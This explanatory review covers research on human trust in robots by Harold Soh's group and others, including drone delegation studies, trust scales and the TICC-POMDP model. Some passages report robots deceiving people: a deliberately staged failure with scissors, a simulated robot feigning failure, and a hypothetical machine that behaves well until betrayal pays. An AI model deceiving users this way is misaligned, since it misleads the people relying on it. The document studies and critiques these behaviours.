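People could tell the drones apart to some extent. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the capability of the better drones at 0.52 and of the worse ones at 0.29. They rated risk-seeking at 0.66 for the drones that sought risk and 0.42 for the cautious ones. At the end, they chose among descriptions of the four types. Between 52.5% and 70% chose correctly, depending on the type, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

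Xie and colleagues then used regression to relate these impressions to trust and delegation. Reported trust rose by 0.42 for each unit of perceived capability and by 0.18 for each unit of perceived risk-seeking. For the decision to delegate, they fitted this equation:

log-odds of delegating = 1.36 + 0.94C − 1.80R − 2.35P + 3.99RP + 2.46T

C is the drone's perceived capability and R is its perceived risk-seeking. P is 1 for participants who prefer the riskier location and 0 for those who prefer the safer one. T is the part of reported trust that C and R do not explain. For participants who prefer the safer location, the weight on R is −1.80, so believing that the drone is risk-seeking makes them less likely to delegate. For those who prefer the riskier location, the weight is −1.80 + 3.99 = 2.19, so the same belief makes them more likely to delegate.

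The next table applies both regressions to a drone with a perceived capability of 0.5, with T set to zero.

| Perceived risk-seeking | Reported trust | Chance of delegating, if the person prefers safety | Chance of delegating, if the person prefers risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 81% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 60% | 77% |

People report more trust in a robot when they perceive it as more risk-seeking, but those who prefer safety become less likely to delegate to it. Xie and colleagues conclude that "calibrating overall trust alone is insufficient" and that people also need accurate beliefs about what a robot can do and what it is trying to do. Even if a designer raised everyone's overall trust to the same level, some people could still delegate when they should take control.

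The alignment effect means that people tended to delegate to a robot whose aims resembled their own. The game encouraged this, because participants had no reason to pay for control if the drone was already going to their preferred location. The result is good evidence that people can infer a robot's aims and use them sensibly, but weaker evidence that they generally favour robots with similar aims. The equation also combines different kinds of intention. In the mapping task, the choice was between accuracy and coverage, so P recorded a preference for accuracy rather than a preference for risk. A robot's aims can also resemble a person's without being good, which raises the question of whose values a robot should follow.

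To check whether every part of the equation was necessary, the researchers compared it with simpler ones using the Akaike criterion, on which a higher value means a worse model. An equation with reported trust as its only predictor scored 82 points worse, though part of that gap may be because it also lacked the participant's own preference. Removing only the drone's intention from the full equation made the score 84 points worse, compared with 39 for removing only capability, so intention mattered to people's decisions.

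Capability and intention also seemed to transfer separately. Mapping required the same photographic ability as searching, and fire-fighting involved the same choice about risk as searching. Ratings of capability changed by 0.14 between searching and mapping and by 0.17 between searching and fire-fighting, while ratings of intention changed by 0.22 and 0.16. A smaller change means more transfer, so intention transferred better to fire-fighting than to mapping. The researchers had predicted this, although their text states the comparison backwards. Both differences are small, and all the ratings come from one online game.

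### Measuring trust

In the drone experiment, participants who thought they were working with another person reported more trust than those who thought they were working with a robot, but they did not delegate significantly more often.

One possible reason is that the question about trust meant something different in each case. Kok and Soh raised this general problem in their 2020 review. A scale has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in different groups and at different times. Without it, a difference in scores may not reflect a difference in trust. Kok and Soh found only one mention of testing for measurement invariance in the literature, and few attempts to confirm on new data that a scale had the structure its designers claimed. The problem also affects the trust-transfer study, which compares ratings from before and after a demonstration. Participants may answer a question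 about trust from their general impression of robots before the demonstration, and simply report whether this robot worked afterwards.

Measuring behaviour or physiological signals does not avoid the problem, since Kok and Soh point out that these measures need the same checks.

Researchers have since tested some of the questionnaires more thoroughly, but studies still measure trust in different ways. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of robot studies, found that 26.5% used custom questions, 20.6% used validated tools, and 23.5% combined several kinds of measure. The choice of questionnaire can matter a great deal, because Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* that existing trust scales measured two different things.

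McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the most widely used trust scale, which has 12 questions. In their first study, 270 people read about an AI system that had performed well or badly. Average trust in a self-driving car was 4.55 out of 7 after a good performance and 2.95 after a bad one, and trust scores predicted whether people intended to use the system. The researchers also produced a three-question version, short enough to ask repeatedly while someone works with a machine. This would suit models like Soh's, which have to track trust over time. But the participants read short stories and stated their intentions without relying on a real system.

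The full scale also averages questions about deception with questions about reliability, so a low score does not show whether a person doubts the system's ability or its aims. That distinction mattered in the drone game. *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (2025) examined a scale that separates competence from benevolence, meaning whether the technology acts in the user's interest. The researchers asked 586 people in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia about facial recognition, and had to drop two of the 11 questions before they could compare the countries. A question about competence worked worst in Singapore and Estonia, and one about risk worked worst in Malaysia and Mongolia.

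*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) combined two questionnaires with measures of behaviour because a scale that works across countries can still miss what happens during a task. One questionnaire asked for judgements, such as what percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and the other asked about feelings, such as unease at the way it moved. A person could give the robot a high score on the first and a low score on the second, so calibrating that person's trust would require identifying which one to address.

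## 2020 to 2026: from mutual calibration to value alignment

The table-clearing robot of 2018 knew what its partner wanted and could assume that the person was able to lift everything on the table. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020), from Soh's group, drops both assumptions. Its robot is designed to help someone who cannot tell it their goal, when neither partner knows at first what the other can do. The robot infers the person's goal and abilities from their behaviour, and teaches the person its own limits. This is mutual calibration, in which each partner forms accurate beliefs about the other. In the NUS Computing feature that year, Soh called trust between people and robots "a two-way street".

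### Goals and abilities

Lee and colleagues named their model the TICC-POMDP, short for Trust-Intent-Capability-Calibration POMDP. Instead of a trust score, it has three hidden parts: the person's goal, the person's abilities, and what the person believes about the robot's abilities. To keep ability separate from everything else, the researchers split each action into an attempt and an outcome:

P(next state | attempt) = P(success) × P(next state | success) + P(failure) × P(next state | failure)

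The chances of success and failure describe the person or robot making the attempt, and the other terms describe how the world works. A designer can therefore swap in a partner with different abilities without rebuilding the rest of the model. The robot estimates each ability by starting with a few imaginary successes and failures, adding each outcome it sees, and dividing the successes by the total.

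A robot can misread what a person wants if it ignores what the person is able to do. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to a bottle of cleaning fluid being on someone's shopping list. It also assumes that the person would reach for the bottle within three turns 80% of the time if it were on the list, and never if it were not. If three turns pass without the person reaching for it, the probability that it is on the list falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1), or about 17%. But if the person cannot pick the bottle up and so does not try, the robot learns nothing from the three turns, and the probability should stay at 50%.

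### A reward for accurate beliefs

The trust-POMDP robot earned nothing for trust itself. Lee and colleagues gave their robot an extra reward on every turn for how closely the person's beliefs about its abilities matched the truth. If p is the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success and q is the real chance, then:

overlap = min(p, q) + min(1 − p, 1 − q)

If a robot can never pick up a packet of sweets, q is 0, and a person who gives it even odds has an overlap of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. If that person started with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, watching three real failures brings their count to one success and four failures. Their estimate falls to 0.2 and the overlap rises to 0.8. The first failure raises the overlap by 0.17 and the third by only 0.05, so the robot gains less from each repeated failure.

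With only two possible outcomes, the overlap is 1 minus the gap between p and q. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time, the reward is 0.8 whether a person estimates 60% or 100%. The reward therefore penalises overtrust and undertrust equally, which makes it the most literal version of Soh's thesis in any of the group's models. It also discourages the robot from pretending to fail at something it does well, as it did in the table-clearing simulation, because that would make the person's beliefs less accurate.

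The robot can teach people what it cannot do without dropping anything. In the experiment, it hovered over the sweets to show that it could not pick them up, and people could signal in a similar way which items they could not take.

One weak point is the assumption that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A person who moved only half as far as the rule prescribes, like those in Biswas and colleagues' study, would still give the robot a 35% chance of success with the sweets after three failures, so the overlap would be 0.65. The robot would estimate it at 0.8 and might stop teaching too early.

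### The shopping experiment

In simulation, the new robot earned more reward than a robot with a standard planner, which inferred the person's goal but had no model of ability and no reward for calibration. Lee and colleagues then recruited 28 people from the university, with an average age of 22.8, and assigned 14 to each robot. Both groups worked at a table with a physical Fetch robot.

Only the participant saw the shopping list. The items were sweets, green cups, yellow cups and corrosive cleaning fluid. Half the yellow cups had a fault visible only under ultraviolet light. The participant could not pick up the cleaning fluid, and the robot could not pick up the sweets. Participants had a 50% chance of choosing a good yellow cup, compared with 80% for the robot. Each partner had six turns a round and each list had eight or nine items, so neither could finish alone. Participants played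 five rounds with a different list each time, and earned a bonus of $1 for completing a list or 50 cents if they collected too much.

Over the last three rounds, teams with the calibrating robot earned significantly higher rewards (t(22) = 3.474, p = 0.002). Among those rounds, only the fourth showed a significant difference on its own. Participants also reported more trust in the calibrating robot at the end (p = 0.037). Their answers did not differ significantly on whether the robot trusted them, understood what they could do or could infer their intentions.

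The reward result is fairly strong for such a small experiment, but the two robots differed in two ways, so modelling the person's abilities might have produced the whole gain, with the calibration reward adding nothing. The trust result is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran four tests on rewards and therefore used a stricter significance threshold of 0.0125 for them. They also ran four tests on the survey questions, and the trust result would not have met that threshold.

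They also excluded four people who said after the last round that the robot was worse than they were at picking up the cleaning fluid, even though they could not pick it up at all. These participants may not have been paying attention, but the experiment was meant to reduce false beliefs about the robot's ability, so excluding them could have made calibration look more successful than it was.

### Is more trust a success?

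Lee and colleagues predicted that mutual calibration would raise trust, and they counted the higher ratings as support. This fits poorly with the aim of accurate trust, because someone who starts out overtrusting a robot should trust it less after learning its limits. Kok and Soh noted in the same year that people tend to overestimate social robots before using one. If so, calibration should often lower trust.

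The calibrating robot was the better partner, since its teams earned more, so participants may have been right to trust it more. The survey cannot confirm this, because participants gave a single rating of whether they trusted the robot "to collaborate with me on this task". A well-calibrated participant would have trusted the robot with the cleaning fluid but not with the sweets, and one rating cannot show both.

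Better evidence comes from asking participants, after every round, whether the robot was better than they were at picking up each item. Their answers gradually came to match the truth. This measures calibration directly, whether trust rises or falls.

Three years later, Zhang and Soh (2023) ran an experiment that aimed to make people rely on a robot less. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, they asked 65 people to imagine washing up while a robot arm passed them dirty utensils. Participants watched videos and decided each time whether to let the robot pass the object or fetch it themselves. They gained 1 point for a good handover and lost 1 for a bad one. They were not told that the robot was reliable with the spatula, whisk and scissors but would always drop the knife, which lost them 10 points.

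One robot passed everything in a fixed order, with the knife last. The other planned around a prediction of what the person would do. If the person accepted both the spatula and the whisk, it deliberately offered the scissors by the wrong end. With the fixed order, 21 of 33 people let the robot pass the knife, compared with 9 of 32 with the planning robot. The average score rose from −4.24 with the fixed order to −1.88 with the planning robot (p = 0.042). Of the 20 people who were offered the scissors by the wrong end, 18 fetched the knife themselves.

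This is the test with human participants that the 2018 simulation lacked, and the staged failure did make people more careful. But even when the plan worked, it earned only 1 point. A spoken warning, if people heeded it, would have earned 3 by letting the robot pass the scissors properly. The staged failure also left people with a false belief about the scissors. Zhang and Soh suggest that future work could try verbal communication.

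Zhang and Soh's planning robot used a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, to predict how a person would react, rather than learning about trust from data on people. A version of GPT-3.5 predicted the ratings from the 2018 trust-transfer study by Soh's group with an average error of 0.158, compared with 0.159 for the hybrid model the group had built and trained for the purpose. Zhang and Soh could not rule out that GPT-3.5's training text had included the published data. A smaller model, FLAN-T5, tended to repeat each participant's earlier rating until the researchers reworded the question, which cut its error from 0.211 to 0.165.

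The predictions also did not account for how people judge objects by shape. Five participants refused to let the robot pass the whisk, so it moved straight on to the knife, which it predicted they would also refuse. All five let it try. They said the knife's handle was like the spatula's, which the robot had managed, while the whisk's was shorter and looked harder to pass.

### Whose values should a robot follow?

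In all these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as success. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to decide what the robot should aim for. Soh discussed this problem, called value alignment, in his Discovering Academia interview. He imagined a robot looking after his two children for an afternoon. He would want them well fed, entertained and unhurt. The robot might know all this but put entertainment first, playing with them for hours without feeding them enough. Or it might give them popcorn and candy, which they would enjoy but he wouldn't want them to have.

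The robot in this example is capable, so more practice at cooking or playing would not help. The example complicates Soh's view of trustworthiness as a property of the robot. In the drone study, people tended to delegate to a drone whose aims resembled their own. By that standard, the children would be right to trust the popcorn robot and their father would be right not to. No one can judge whether trust in the robot's intentions is well calibrated without first settling whose goals it should serve. Soh raises this question, pointing out that values differ between cultures and individuals, but does not answer it.

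He also says that people are "notorious for saying one thing and then doing another", which makes it hard for a robot to decide whether to learn from their words or their actions. A parent might ask for healthy meals but hand out sweets whenever the children get restless. A robot that learned only from behaviour would conclude that the parent wanted them to have sweets. The TICC-POMDP avoids this problem because its users always act consistently with their goals and cannot state them.

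Soh's group has worked on inverse reinforcement learning, the general technique behind such learning, which is used to infer a person's goals from their actions. In 2020, Sreejith Balakrishnan, Soh and others published a method for searching efficiently through the possible goals. Balakrishnan later completed a doctoral thesis on value alignment, according to the CLeAR Lab.

When the interviewers asked whether it might be easier to align people with robots than robots with people, Soh said it would probably take both. Designers would build in some social norms, and the robot would then learn about each person and adapt as norms changed. People would learn too, as they did with smartphones. Soh's seven-year-old, for example, had seen a robot crash into a wall and had a fair idea of what today's robots can and cannot do.

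### Chatbots and understanding

Soh applied the same reasoning to chatbots. He said that anyone who knows how these systems are trained has an idea of their limits, "and then you wouldn't trust them inappropriately". This is plausible for broad limits, such as a chatbot's lack of information about events after its training, but knowing how a chatbot was trained is less help in judging a particular answer. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment knew that the AI adviser made mistakes, but they could not always tell when.

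His other concern was what chatbots do to relationships between people. He had recently chatted with ChatGPT as he would with a friend, just for fun, and saw no harm in using AI as a sounding board for mental wellness. He said the harm comes when these systems become "barriers to communication rather than being conduits for it". His example was a trial of ChatGPT as a teaching assistant for students who get stuck at one or two in the morning. He also agreed with an interviewer that AI could act as a conduit by showing a professor where a class was struggling in time to change the lessons.

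Calibrated trust does not cover this concern. A lonely person could know exactly how reliable a chatbot is and still stop calling their friends. Similar worries now extend to robots. *Experts warn of new risks as humanoid robots enter personal spaces* (Yap, 2026) reports warnings that lifelike machines could leave people, especially children and older people, more vulnerable to emotional attachment, misinformation and loss of privacy.

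### What if the robot is deceiving people?

Chen and colleagues assumed in 2018 that people would not expect their robot to deceive them. The trust-transfer models similarly treat every success or failure as honest evidence of ability. The knife experiment relied on the robot deceiving people with a staged failure. Almost everyone who saw the failure acted as though it were real, which suggests that the assumption about people is realistic.

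The TICC-POMDP does not solve this problem. It includes the person's beliefs about what the robot can do but not about what the robot is trying to do, because Lee and colleagues assume both partners want the same thing. This form of mutual calibration therefore leaves out half of what the drone study found people need to know.

The gap matters most for a machine that behaves well to win trust. Someone who starts by counting one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then sees 18 real successes, will put the chance of another success at 19 in 20. If the machine will behave well only until it can gain from betrayal, those 18 successes are almost no evidence of what it will do then. Aroyo and colleagues' treasure-hunt robot exploited people's trust in this way.

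Recent evidence on overreliance makes the assumption of honesty look riskier. The adviser in Srinivasan and Thomason's study was not trying to mislead anyone, yet high trust made doctors less likely to catch its errors. A deceptive adviser could give accurate advice until it was highly trusted and would then face less scrutiny. Assuming honesty is reasonable for a robot arm whose designers specified its goal. It is harder to justify for a language model, because developers train the model on examples and have to infer much of what it is trying to do from its behaviour. Calibrating trust in a language model therefore requires evidence about its aims as well as a record of its successes.

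### Proof as a basis for trust

Formal verification could supply some of that evidence. It proves mathematically that a system, as described by a model, always meets a stated requirement, such as never letting go of a cup before the person is holding it. The proof would cover occasions nobody has yet observed, and would hold whatever the robot's goal.

In 2020, Kok and Soh called for researchers to combine these methods with models of human trust, which very few had tried. They cited a framework that lets assistive robots demonstrate their trustworthiness when handing over objects, and a logic for expressing statements about trust that software can check. A designer might want to prove, for example, that a person will never leave the knife to a robot that is likely to drop it. Kok and Soh warned that existing tools would have to handle far more complex situations, and that a guarantee means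 little if the model behind it does not represent the task well. The second problem is serious for trust, because even the group's best model of trust made sizeable errors, and a proof based on such a model would carry those errors. A proof also could not settle what the childminding robot should value, since someone has to write the requirement first.

Soh's later work has concentrated more on the machine than on the person's trust in it. The CLeAR Lab lists LTLDoG, a planning method that generates a robot's movements under rules written in a formal logic about the order of events. It is related to Kok and Soh's proposal but does not include human trust. NUS Computing's *Exploring DiffPath* (2024) describes a method by Alvin Heng, Alexandre Thiery and Soh for recognising inputs unlike those in a system's training data, such as a picture of a rhinoceros shown to a program trained on cats.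 A robot with this ability could warn its owner when it faced something unfamiliar, which would help people judge when to rely on it.

He has also worked on what a robot should tell people. AI Singapore's *Creating robots that are clever communicators* describes MIRROR, a system that starts with the robot's model of itself and learns how a particular person differs from that model. In a driving simulator, 21 volunteers reported that its spoken and visual help was useful on a foggy motorway, and they had fewer collisions. Soh said he wanted to develop robots and AI that offer information before people ask for it. Such help is closer to a timely warning than to a staged failure, although the volunteers reported on its usefulness, not on whether they trusted it.

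### Soh's recent statements

Soh continued to speak about trust in 2022. He gave a keynote called *Trustworthy Robots for Human-Robot Interaction* at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and spoke at the University of Pennsylvania that December. GRASP Lab's *Fall 2022 GRASP SFI* (2022) says he planned to end that talk with the challenges of making robots "that we trust to operate in social environments". In 2023, the conference Robotics: Science and Systems gave him an Early Career Spotlight, and the CLeAR Lab announced that his talk would be on human-robot interaction and robot learning.

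His keynotes at the robotics conference ICRA then turned to other subjects: generative models in 2024 and, according to the CLeAR Lab, a foundation model for agents in embodied AI systems in 2025. The lab's paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is about guiding flow models, a type of generative model. CLeAR Lab's *About CLeAR* still lists better models of human trust among its aims, but public statements by Soh about calibrating trust are hard to find from 2025 or 2026. NUS Computing's *Robots at Singapore's AI Zone to Clean, Patrol and Deliver Goods* (2026) quotes comments he made that May about Singapore's prospects in robotics. He called Singapore itself "a trusted international hub" and credited its institutions, technical talent and experience with urban technology.
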